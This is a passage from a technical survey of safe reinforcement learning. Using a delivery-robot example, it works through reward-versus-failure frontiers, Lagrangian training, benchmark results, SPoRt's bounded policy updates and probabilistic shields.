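As the limit δ on failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02, each additional 0.1 percentage point raises the achievable reward by about 0.21. Raising the limit above 0.02 has no effect, because the fast policy already meets it and no policy earns a higher reward. If the robot may also refuse trips, which earns no reward and never fails, it can meet any limit down to δ = 0. Raising δ from 0 to 0.001 then increases the reward by 6, almost 30 times the gain from an equal increase between 0.001 and 0.02.

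These figures assume that the designer knows both failure probabilities exactly. If the verifier can prove only that the fast policy fails with probability at most 0.05, the robot can take the fast route on only 18% of trips and earns 6.73. A tighter analysis could therefore add up to 1.16 per trip, which helps a designer decide how much computing time to spend on it.

### Computing the frontier of a larger model

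For a finite model, linear programming can find the best policy at a given threshold. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, did this for combinations of probabilities of reaching given states. The same approach works for a reward and a failure limit. Its variables are y(s, a), the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. Write α(s) for the probability of starting in s and r(s, a) for the reward. The programme is:

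- Maximise Σ r(s, a) · y(s, a), the expected total reward.
- For every state s in which the run continues, require Σ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′). The agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there.
- Require Σ P(failure | s, a) · y(s, a) ≤ δ.
- Require every y(s, a) to be at least 0.

As with an expected-cost limit, the left side of the third condition equals the failure probability only if a run can fail at most once. If a run can fail more than once, the designer can add a flag to the state that switches from 0 to 1 at the first failure and stays there, and count only the moves that switch it. A horizon of T steps also requires a step counter in the state.

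Under the policy given by the solution, the agent in state s takes action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s. The delivery robot has a single decision, at the loading dock, so its programme has two variables that add up to 1, and the solution is y(fast) = 9/19. In larger models, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, because a corner solution of a linear programme has no more positive variables than constraints, and here there is one constraint per state plus one for the failure limit.

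The step counter can make the programme impractically large. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) avoids this by maximising weighted sums of the objectives, working backwards one step at a time as in the warehouse table. Each set of weights gives a point on the frontier, and a few well-chosen points often describe the curve adequately. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 150 times. Etessami and colleagues prove that the number of corners on the curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, which can make an exact description infeasible. They also prove that an approximation of any chosen accuracy remains feasible.

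The frontier never falls as δ grows, because any policy that meets a strict threshold also meets a looser one. It is also concave, meaning that each further increase in δ of the same size adds no more reward than the one before. This is because a fair coin toss before each run can choose between the best policies at two thresholds. The failure probability and reward of this mixture are both halfway between those of the two policies, so the frontier at the middle threshold is at least that high. Tightening a threshold by some amount therefore loses at least as much reward as loosening it by the same amount gains.

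### The exchange rate between reward and failure

The slope of the frontier is the Lagrange multiplier of the failure limit, λ, which is the reward gained per unit of extra failure probability. λ also acts as the penalty on failure if the designer drops the limit and maximises R − λF instead. The fast policy then scores 10 − 0.02λ and the slow one 6 − 0.001λ, and the two are equal at λ = 4/0.019, or about 211. By choosing δ = 0.01, the designer gives up reward as if preventing one collision were worth 211 units, the reward of about 21 fast trips. Whether that is a reasonable value depends on the harm a collision does.

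No fixed collision penalty reliably produces the 47% mix. The fast policy scores best when the penalty is below 211, and the slow policy scores best when it is above 211. At exactly 211, the mix and the two pure policies score the same, so nothing favours the mix. A designer who adjusts the penalty by trial and error will therefore see the failure probability jump between 0.02 and 0.001 without passing through 0.01.

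### Should a controller choose at random?

With one fixed route, the robot earns 6 at δ = 0.01, which is 1.89 less per trip than with the random mix. The fixed route may still be the better choice, because the mix meets the threshold only on average. On a trip through the hall, the robot fails with probability 0.02, twice the threshold, and people in the hall encounter it only on those trips. If the threshold is meant to protect them on every trip, the mix doesn't meet it.

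Randomness can also be undesirable in itself. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. An efficient algorithm can find the best stochastic policy under an expected-cost limit, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The paper therefore offers an efficient approximation.

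The robot could get the same average without tossing a coin by taking the fast route on 9 of every 19 trips. It would do better still if it chose trips when the hall is quiet. In models with continuous states and actions, deterministic policies are generally sufficient, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains. Roughly speaking, the exact state can replace the coin. For example, the robot could choose its route by its precise battery voltage at departure.

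The benefit of randomising does not always show in practice. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares deterministic and stochastic versions of one method under a cost budget. The stochastic version scored higher on two circling tasks (0.55 against 0.47, and 0.58 against 0.45) but lower on two button-pressing tasks (0.07 against 0.16, and 0.12 against 0.14). The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so these differences are uncertain.

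### Moving towards the frontier or along it

So far the robot has had only two policies to choose from. Suppose further training teaches it to brake before the blind corner, giving a policy that fails with probability 0.008 and earns 9.5. A mix of the two original policies with the same failure probability earns only 7.47. The line between the original policies was therefore the best the designer could do with those two, not the true frontier.

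At δ = 0.01, the robot can now brake at the corner on five trips out of six and skip it on the sixth, which earns 9.58 instead of 7.89. It could also brake on every trip, which would be safer and more rewarding than the old mix. Such refinement moves the robot towards the frontier. Replacing the braking policy with the slow one moves it along the frontier (assuming no better policy exists), lowering reward by 3.5 units and failure probability by 0.7 percentage points.

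For a neural policy in a complex environment, nobody knows the highest reward achievable at each safety threshold. If reward drops after a designer tightens the threshold, the drop may be unavoidable, or training may have failed to find a better policy. The experiments below include examples of both.

### Varying a limit on the failure probability

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) varied a limit on the failure probability itself. In apprenticeship learning, the agent infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Since experts usually demonstrate successes, the agent may not learn what to avoid. In an 8 × 8 grid world where moves sometimes go astray, the expert's policy entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. After training on 10,000 demonstrations that never entered an unsafe cell, the agent's policy entered one with probability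 82.6%.

The method uses a counterexample loop to keep the policy within the safety limit. Whenever a model checker finds that a candidate policy's probability of failure exceeds the limit, the learner gives more weight to avoiding the failing paths and less to imitating the expert. At the end, it returns the safe candidate closest to the expert. With limits of 20% and 5%, the grid-world policies failed with probability 19.0% and 4.2%, respectively.

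Zhou and Li then tried a range of safety limits on two standard tasks, learning one policy per limit. In cart-pole, failure means the pole leans more than 20 degrees while the cart is well off centre on the same side. More steps are better. In mountain-car, failure means breaking a speed limit near either hilltop. Fewer steps are better in this task, and the car must arrive within 66 steps.

| Limit | Cart-pole: failure probability | Cart-pole: average steps | Mountain-car: failure probability | Mountain-car: average steps |
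|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | – | – |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Never arrives |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | – | – |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | Never arrives |

Zhou and Li conclude that a tighter limit restricts how well the agent can perform. The extremes support this, since the safest cart-pole policy lets the pole drop. Between the extremes, much of the apparent loss in performance comes from the search missing better policies that the limit allows. On cart-pole, the policy found under the 10% limit lasts 136 steps, longer than the one found under the 30% limit, even though the 30% limit allows both. On mountain-car, the policy found under the 20% limit never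 reaches the top, while the one found under the 30% limit reaches it in 64 steps and also meets the 20% limit, with a failure probability of 18.9%.

The policies' failure probabilities are also well below the limits, partly because the policies are all deterministic. At the 5% limit on cart-pole, the learned policy has a failure probability of only 0.04% and lasts 83 steps. Randomly selecting the policy learned at the 10% limit for 69% of runs and this one for the rest would meet the 5% limit and last about 120 steps on average. These failure probabilities are for a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, while the step counts come from 5,000 runs in the simulator. Cloete and colleagues' SPoRt, covered in the next section, also measures reward against a bound on the failure probability.

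### Varying a limit on expected cost

Recent benchmarks mostly limit the expected total cost of an episode, so they are only indirect evidence about failure thresholds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each policy for 500 million steps, used ten random seeds and set a default limit of 25 units of cost per episode. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm that adjusts its penalty during training, with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it to 35 increased it, as concavity predicts.

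The table compares ordinary training without a limit, using the algorithm PPO, with the highest-earning method whose average cost was below 25.

| Task and level | Reward, no limit | Cost, no limit | Reward, best within limit | Cost, best within limit | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal, 1 | 64.5 | 227.7 | 64.3 | 24.4 | −0.3% |
| Visit goals among hazards, 1 | 36.6 | 100.4 | 34.3 | 24.9 | −6% |
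| Circle inside a boundary, 1 | 127.0 | 45.0 | 114.5 | 24.7 | −10% |
| Reach with a robot arm, 1 | 205.9 | 84.8 | 176.6 | 6.2 | −14% |
| Humanoid with a speed limit, 1 | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 | −55% |
| Spider walking with raised feet, 3 | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | −99% |
| Visit goals among hazards, 2 | 30.0 | 97.3 | 73.3 | 24.6 | +144% |

The same numerical limit barely reduces reward on the block-pushing task, where PPO passes through hazards it could avoid with almost no loss. It removes almost all of the humanoid's reward, which comes largely from the speed that the limit forbids. The improvement in the last row can't come from the limit itself, because a limit never raises the best attainable reward. PPO must have stopped far short of that maximum.

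*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows the same dependence on the task. With a limit of 20 on every task, PPO-Lagrangian still earned 23.5 on a navigation task but only 1.8 on block pushing and 2.6 on button pressing. The paper therefore recommends a separate limit for each task, neither too loose nor too tight. Choosing limits this way makes a benchmark informative, but it is a poor way to set them for deployment because the harm from a failure does not depend on how well an algorithm learns.

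*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to positive limits for this reason. It argues that they confuse the safety requirement with a training setting and, like König and colleagues, insists on a limit of zero. The criticism of benchmark limits seems right, but the delivery robot could meet a limit of zero only by staying at the dock.

### One policy for several limits

Tracing a frontier usually takes a new training run for each limit. Some newer methods train a single policy that takes the limit as an input, so the designer can change the limit after training. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method of this kind that learns from a fixed dataset, for use where requirements vary between deployments.

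A policy may not respond to the limit it is given. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares its method, CAPS, with an older one called CDT under tight, medium and loose cost limits, using three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. On a button-pressing task, CDT's reward was 0.51 under the tight limits and 0.54 under the loose ones. Its actual cost rose by about a fifth, but because the loose limits were six times higher, its cost relative to the limit fell from 9.6 times to 1.9 times. CAPS stayed within the medium and loose limits on that task but earned almost no reward. On a circling task, CDT did better than CAPS under the tight limits, earning 0.54 within the limit while CAPS earned 0.27 and exceeded it by 27%.

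In *GAS* (2026), CDT again violates tight limits and is too cautious under loose ones, while the newer method follows the limit more closely. Training on varied limits may also help at any single limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simple navigation task, models trained on varied limits earned 0.12 to 0.17 more reward than models trained on a fixed limit, and exceeded their limit 8.5 to 9.7 percentage points less often.

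All of these are expected-cost limits. Even if the input were a failure threshold, setting it to 0.01 would not prove that the policy meets it. The policy behaves differently at each setting, so each one needs its own verification.

### Why trained policies miss their limit

Lagrangian methods, the usual way to train under a limit, adjust the penalty during training. In the standard version, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ grows whenever the cost exceeds the budget. This can go wrong for the delivery robot. While λ is below 211, the robot learns the fast route and collides too often, so λ rises. Once λ passes 211, the slow route becomes best and λ starts to fall again. If the designer stops training at an arbitrary moment, the robot may end up with either policy instead of the 47% mix.

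In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute such oscillations and overshoot to a penalty that responds only to the accumulated violation. They add terms for the current violation and its rate of change, as engineers do in thermostats and cruise controls. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, this version violated the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it.

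Delay makes the problem worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ jumps from no penalty to the maximum when the average cost crosses the limit. If cost estimates arrive late, the penalty responds to a policy that has already changed. Some methods learn a separate penalty for each state to control local risks more finely, but according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this amplifies the oscillations.

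A failure threshold also adds noise. If a policy fails with probability exactly 0.01 and the algorithm updates λ after every 100 episodes, 37% of the batches will contain no failures and 26% will contain two or more. The penalty then moves up and down even though the policy's failure rate equals the threshold.

Policies can also stay further below the cost limit than they need to, which sacrifices reward. Tomilin and colleagues tested another Lagrangian method, SACLag, on four tasks. On two of them, its costs settled at 5.4 and 0.4 against a limit of 25, and it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which used most of the allowed cost. Across their main experiments, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of cases, more than any other method, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two of 24 cases.

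Some apparent violations are harmless. When a limit binds, the best policy sits exactly on it, so measurement error alone will put about half of perfectly trained policies slightly over. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, count average costs of 25.1 and 25.2 as unsafe. For deployment, the designer should therefore train for a failure probability below δ. The 47% mix fails with probability exactly 0.01, so it would pass the 1,693-trip test from the section on test runs only 5% of the time. To pass about three times in four, the robot needs a failure probability of 0.005, which lowers its reward from 7.89 to 6.84.

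An average cost within the limit can also hide dangerous episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals. Compared with unconstrained training, Stooke and colleagues' method lowered the average cost from 19.9 to 13.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, up from 68. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can react when little is left. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, and its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.96 for unconstrained training. If any cost counts as a failure, the method made failure much less likely while reducing reward by about 5%. However, it can be hard to tune. In Tomilin and colleagues' version, depending on the budget's discount factor, the policy either ignored the limit or, on two of three tasks, earned no reward.

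### When safety costs nothing

Safety and reward conflict only when the safety limit binds and the policy already earns as much reward as it can at its level of safety. Otherwise, unsafe behaviour may earn little or no extra reward. In one episode of Tomilin and colleagues' navigation task, PPO went through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained policy went around most of them and reached 31. On mountain-car, VESPA's counterexample training raised both safety and reward. Ji and Filieri's method reduced violations during exploration and earned rewards comparable to ordinary learning. In the last two cases, ordinary training had evidently left room for improvement.

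Better training can matter more than the choice of limit. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much PPO-Lagrangian could change its policy in one update, its reward on the block-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed at about 25. These figures come from three seeds and shorter runs, but the gain is too large to dismiss. A designer who blamed the cost limit of 25 for the original low reward would have relaxed the limit unnecessarily. *SHAPO* (2026) likewise reports that a modified optimiser improved safety, reward or both on each of four tasks.

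A safety limit doesn't always cause the fall in reward seen under it. On the task where a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2, already within the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned only 2,793. Its penalty starts at zero and grows only when the cost exceeds the limit, and no method's average cost ever exceeded it on this task. The penalty therefore probably played no part, and the gap more likely reflects variation between runs. On the hardest tasks, Tomilin and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals extend about 30% either side of the average even with ten seeds. A designer who compares thresholds using one training run at each limit could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the stricter threshold.

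## How to raise performance while staying within the threshold

The delivery robot's slow policy fails on 0.1% of trips, and δ = 0.01 allows 1%, so the designer has room to make the robot faster. With a good simulator, the simplest approach is to train a faster policy in simulation and test it like any other. But some machines have to learn in the real world, where every intermediate version of the policy makes real trips. The designer then needs either a bound on each new version's failure rate before it runs, or a component that overrides dangerous actions while it runs.

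### Capping how far the new policy can move

SPoRt, a method by Cloete and colleagues, provides a bound in advance. It needs a base policy that is already safe but does not need a model of the environment.

1. Run the base policy many times and use the binomial formula to obtain an upper bound, ε_base, on its failure probability.
2. Choose the threshold δ for the new policy and the maximum number of steps in a run, T.
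3. Solve ε_base × α^T = δ for α, which gives α = (δ/ε_base)^(1/T).
4. Train the new policy, but never let it take any action in any state with more than α times the base policy's probability.

The new policy's failure probability is then at most ε_base × α^T. The probability of a run that crashes after 21 steps, for example, is the product of the probabilities of its start state, its 21 actions and their 21 outcomes. The environment determines the probabilities of the start state and the outcomes, so these are the same for both policies. Each action is at most α times as likely as before, so the run is at most α^21 times as likely. The same reasoning applies to every run that ends in failure, and therefore to their total probability.

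For ε_base = 0.009, the bound in the experiment below, the caps are:

| Threshold δ | α for 21 steps | α for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| 0.02 | 1.039 | 1.008 |
| 0.05 | 1.085 | 1.017 |
| 0.1 | 1.121 | 1.024 |
| 1 (no protection) | 1.251 | 1.048 |

A cap of 1.12 is tight, because if the base policy speeds up with probability 0.5 in some state, the new policy may do so with probability 0.56 at most. Whatever α is, the new policy can't take an action that the base policy never takes. If the delivery robot's slow policy never enters the hall, SPoRt can make the robot drive faster through the service corridor but can't discover the direct route. Cloete and colleagues list this kind of dependence on the base policy as a limitation. The base policy has to be stochastic and should ideally try a fairly wide range of actions.

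Their own policies draw continuous commands, such as a turning speed, from a bell curve. Their formula for the cap implies that the average command can shift by at most about 0.11 of the base policy's standard deviation at α = 1.12, 1.2 standard deviations at α = 5, and 2.5 at α = 100.

To enforce the cap, an optimiser replaces the bell curve that the new network outputs at each step with the closest one that stays within α. This takes milliseconds. The robot acts only on the replacement, even during training, so the bound covers every intermediate version of the policy as well as the final one.

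### A 2% gain with the guarantee, 14% without it

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within a time limit without first entering a hazard. They ran the base policy about 10,000 times and computed an upper bound on its failure probability of ε_base = 0.009, with a confidence parameter β of one in ten million. That bound corresponds to about 45 failures, so the base policy probably fails on roughly 0.45% of runs.

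They also kept T small in two ways. The robot makes decisions a tenth as often as it would by default. And after training the base policy with a limit of 100 steps, they cut the limit to 21, since a typical run took only 14. At the default decision rate, those 21 steps would be 210, and the cap for δ = 0.1 would fall from 1.12 to 1.01.

The task was to reach the goal as quickly as possible. One new policy learned under the cap, while the other learned separately to drive straight at the goal and ignore the hazard, with the cap applied only when it ran. Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes for each setting of α and computed a second bound from the measured results. The step counts are averages over successful episodes.

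| α | Bound in advance | Trained under the cap: measured bound | Steps | Trained separately: measured bound | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | About 0.025 | 14.0 | About 0.025 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | About 0.025 | 13.7 | About 0.025 | 13.7 |
| 100 | None | About 0.025 | 12.0 | Much higher | 11.3 |

At α = 1.12, episodes are 2.1% shorter, but the guaranteed bound is eleven times higher. The advance bound reaches 1 near α = 1.25 and guarantees nothing beyond that point. At α = 100, the policy trained under the cap is 14.3% faster than the base policy, with no visible loss of safety. The separately trained policy is 19.3% faster, but its average path crosses the hazard and it fails far more often.

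The advance bound is loose because it has to cover the worst case at every step. Suppose the delivery robot makes 21 decisions on a trip and only one of them, whether to brake at the blind corner, affects collisions. With α = 1.12, the chance of not braking, and therefore the failure probability, can rise by at most 12%. But SPoRt does not identify which decision matters, so it applies the factor of 1.12 to all 21, giving 10.8. The bound also doesn't distinguish shifts toward dangerous actions from shifts away from them. Making some actions more likely makes others less likely, and if those others are the dangerous ones, the policy becomes safer even though its bound gets worse.

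The measured bound of 0.025 is misleading in a different way. At α = 1 the new policy is the base policy, so the same behaviour gets a bound of 0.009 from one sample and 0.025 from the other because the samples contain different numbers of runs. If the 1,000 test episodes use the same β of one in ten million, the bound is 0.016 even with no failures. A policy that fails on 0.45% of runs would fail about four times in 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.026. The flat line at 0.025 is therefore consistent with a failure rate that hardly changed between α = 1 and α = 100, although 1,000 runs are too few to rule out a modest increase.

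A designer with δ = 0.03 and a good simulator could accept the α = 100 policy, which is 14% faster, because its own 1,000 episodes give a valid sampled bound. With δ = 0.01, the advance bound permits only α = 1.005, which is hardly worth the effort. SPoRt's guarantee is most useful when the new policy must have a bound before anyone runs it, runs are short, and the base policy is much safer than the threshold requires. In other cases, the cap still seems to be a good training method, but the evidence for safety has to come from testing afterwards.

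The same theorem covers changes in the environment. If wear on the motors makes each possible outcome of an action at most 1% more likely, the bound over 21 steps rises by a factor of 1.01^21, or about 1.23. The theorem gives no bound if wear makes a previously impossible outcome possible.

### Judging a new policy from the old policy's records

If a designer also has a large log of the old policy's runs, safe policy improvement methods can use it to find a new policy that, with high probability, earns at least as much reward as the old one, sometimes minus a small margin. Many of these methods copy the old policy wherever the log contains too little data to justify a change.

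"Safe" here refers to reward. The delivery robot's fast policy earns more reward than the slow one, so it counts as an improvement at any confidence level, even though it collides twenty times as often. Subtracting a penalty for collisions changes that result only if the penalty is above 211, the exchange rate from the section on the frontier.

Seldonian algorithms let the designer state the safety requirement separately from the reward. For the robot, the requirement might be a failure probability of at most 0.01, with 95% confidence. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns no solution and the designer keeps the old policy.

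Papers in this area often use δ for the confidence parameter β rather than for the failure limit, so an algorithm with "δ = 0.05" might enforce a failure limit of 0.01 or 0.5.

Long runs are a problem here too. The algorithm can use the old policy's log to estimate how often a new policy would fail, weighting each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it than the old policy did. This weight is the product of the per-step ratios that SPoRt caps. In long runs, the products vary so much that a few runs carry most of the weight, and the estimate becomes too uncertain to pass the test.

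### Shields that judge one action at a time

A shield is a separate component that checks each action as the policy runs and replaces the ones that are too risky. It doesn't change the policy, so the robot could still use its fast one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) develops a version for environments where some risk is unavoidable. For each available action, a model checker computes the probability of eventually reaching a failure state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield stores these probabilities in a table and looks them up as the agent runs.

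It could compare them with an absolute limit, such as 0.01. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their parameter, which they call δ and which is κ below to avoid confusion with the safety threshold, lies between 0 and 1. The shield allows an action if

κ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

With κ = 1 it allows only the safest action or others that are equally safe, with κ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the lowest risk, and with κ = 0 it blocks nothing. A higher κ is therefore stricter, whereas a higher safety threshold is looser. The two kinds of limit can give very different results for the delivery robot:

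| Situation | Risk of each action | Absolute limit of 0.01 allows | Relative limit, κ = 0.5, allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hall | Wait 0, drive slowly 0.0005, drive fast 0.002 | All three | Only waiting |
| Blind corner | Brake 0.004, coast 0.007, drive fast 0.03 | Braking and coasting | Braking and coasting |
| Person steps out | Brake hard 0.05, swerve 0.08, carry on 0.6 | Nothing | Braking hard and swerving |

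When no action satisfies the absolute limit, as in an emergency, the designer has to add a rule for what happens next. The relative limit always allows at least one action, but it is too strict in the empty hall. Doing nothing there carries no risk, so any multiple of the lowest risk is also zero, and every risky action is blocked. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering κ temporarily when the agent stops making progress, but in the hall only κ = 0 would help. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in every task tested. Each task had some way of avoiding failure entirely, so the relative shield blocked every risky choice at any κ above zero. The paper adds a version that allows a fixed amount of risk above that of the safest action.

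Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the agent has to avoid ghosts, and in a simulated warehouse, where it drives a forklift among other forklifts. Scores are averages over 300 training episodes, and success means clearing the maze in Pac-Man or delivering every package in the warehouse.

| Task | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
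| Small maze, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| Medium maze, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| Larger maze, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| Largest maze, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse, 2 crossings shielded | −186 | −28 | 16% | 31% |
| Warehouse, 8 crossings shielded | −186 | 420 | 16% | 71% |

The shield raised the score everywhere, as expected when a collision loses 500 points and ends the episode. The agents were also early in training and used simple, hand-picked inputs. A fully trained agent would already avoid many of the collisions, and the shield might then reduce its reward. The experiments compare shielded agents with unshielded ones but don't compare different values of κ, so they don't show how much a stricter setting would reduce reward. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit worked much better than shielding two, and shielding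 more than eight added little. A designer may therefore need to compute a shield only for the few places where most collisions happen.

The risks cover only the next ten steps. This was too short with three or four ghosts, because they could surround the agent before the shield detected any danger.

### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action differs from a limit on the risk of the whole run, and how the two relate depends on which risk the shield measures.

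The immediate risk of an action is the probability that it leads to failure on the next step. If every action has an immediate risk of at most 0.0001, the failure probability over 200 steps is at most 1 − 0.9999^200 = 0.0198, or about 2%. To meet δ = 0.01 over 200 steps, the limit has to be about 0.00005 per step. Dividing δ by the number of steps gives a valid limit, provided the robot always has an action that satisfies it.

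Immediate risk often rises too late for an agent to avoid an accident. For example, a robot driving fast towards a glass door has an immediate risk of zero until the last metre, when no action can stop it in time. Jansen and colleagues therefore use the eventual risk, which is already high while the robot can still brake.

But eventual risks don't add up in the same way, because each one assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible from then on. Suppose the shield allows any action with an eventual risk of at most 0.01, and the robot takes 200 actions that each have a 1% chance of causing a collision. The shield allows every action because the robot could stop and be safe after each one. If the robot never stops, it collides with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

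Heck and colleagues give an example in which the relative limit fails too. An agent makes three moves, and the last has an unavoidable failure probability of 0.1. At each of the first two moves, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The safest policy fails with probability 0.1. Either risky action alone raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with κ = 0.5, which allows risks up to 0.2, permits the risky action at both moves. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds the 0.2 limit.

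Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make failure likely even with the shield. They describe a stricter alternative that calculates each action's risk by assuming the worst possible later decisions instead of the best. An absolute limit on this risk holds whatever the agent does next, but it can leave the agent with too few permitted actions to do its task, or with none in some states.

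### Shields that keep to a limit for the whole run

Heck and colleagues looked for shields that guarantee a threshold over the whole run. They proved that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every policy within the threshold and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it.

A version of the argument applies to the delivery robot. Half of all trips go to the north wing and half to the south wing. Each wing has a shortcut with a collision probability of 0.02, and the rest of the journey is safe. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts fails with probability 0.01, which meets the threshold δ = 0.01, but a policy that takes both fails with probability 0.02. When the robot approaches the northern shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on a trip to the south. If the shield allows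 the northern shortcut, it has to block the southern one, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes only the southern shortcut. If it blocks the northern shortcut, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes only that one.

This conflict disappears when the threshold is zero, because the shield can then evaluate each action independently of the rest of the policy. Traditional shields, which allow no avoidable risk, rely on this.

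The designer can resolve the conflict in several ways. The optimistic shield described by Heck and colleagues adds up the risks taken on the current trip, weighting each by the probability that the robot reached that point, and assumes that the robot behaves perfectly elsewhere. In the example, it counts 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for either shortcut, so it allows both and fails to meet the threshold. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case in the other wing and blocks both shortcuts. It meets the threshold, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a traditional shield did.

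Their more useful proposal is to build the shield from recorded behaviour. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. The algorithm then considers each logged choice, together with the history that led to it, and allows the choice only if the worst policy that the shield would then permit still meets the threshold. If the northern shortcut comes first in the log, the shield allows it and blocks the southern one. The order determines which choices use the risk allowance, so a designer should put the choices that save the most time first.

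A shield can also come to allow more choices while the agent is running. It blocks each new choice the first time the agent tries it, then allows it from the next episode on if the threshold permits. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would break the safety guarantee, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward with no regard for safety. The per-action shield is the version with a fixed allowance above the safest action.

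| Task and unshielded failure probability | Threshold | Traditional shield: actions allowed | Per-action shield: failure probability | Actions allowed | Shield built from logs: failure probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, 0.240 | 0.01 | 21% | 0.001 | 21% | 0.010 | 22% |
| Drone delivery, 0.240 | 0.05 | 21% | 0.001 | 21% | 0.050 | 26% |
| Drone delivery, 0.240 | 0.2 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 66% |
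| Power management, 0.479 | 0.01 | 77% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.010 | 79% |
| Power management, 0.479 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.050 | 85% |
| Power management, 0.479 | 0.2 | 77% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.097 | 91% |

The per-action shield tends to block either almost every risky choice or none, and the designer can't easily predict which. In the power-management task it never intervened, and the agent failed nearly half the time even at a threshold of 0.01. The shield built from logs always met the threshold and usually used most of the risk it allowed. At strict thresholds, though, the agent gained little freedom. On the drone task, moving from a traditional shield to a threshold of 0.01 raised the share of permitted actions by only one percentage point. Heck and colleagues don't report reward, so it's unclear how much the extra freedom improves performance.

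Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Even the slowest of these shields handled about 700 decisions a second, and in most cases the log-based shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. The larger difficulty is that Heck and colleagues assume the designer knows all the model's transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers strict guarantees during and after training, and its method is meant to scale better than linear programming, but it also requires known safety dynamics. Two other recent papers address cases where the model is uncertain. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from a fixed dataset and draws on safe policy improvement.

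### Switching to a fallback policy

The designer can also let a second, more cautious policy take over when danger rises, instead of replacing single actions. For the delivery robot, the fast policy would drive until the estimated risk exceeded a limit, and the slow policy would then drive until the risk fell again. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of switch with two ways of looking for failures.

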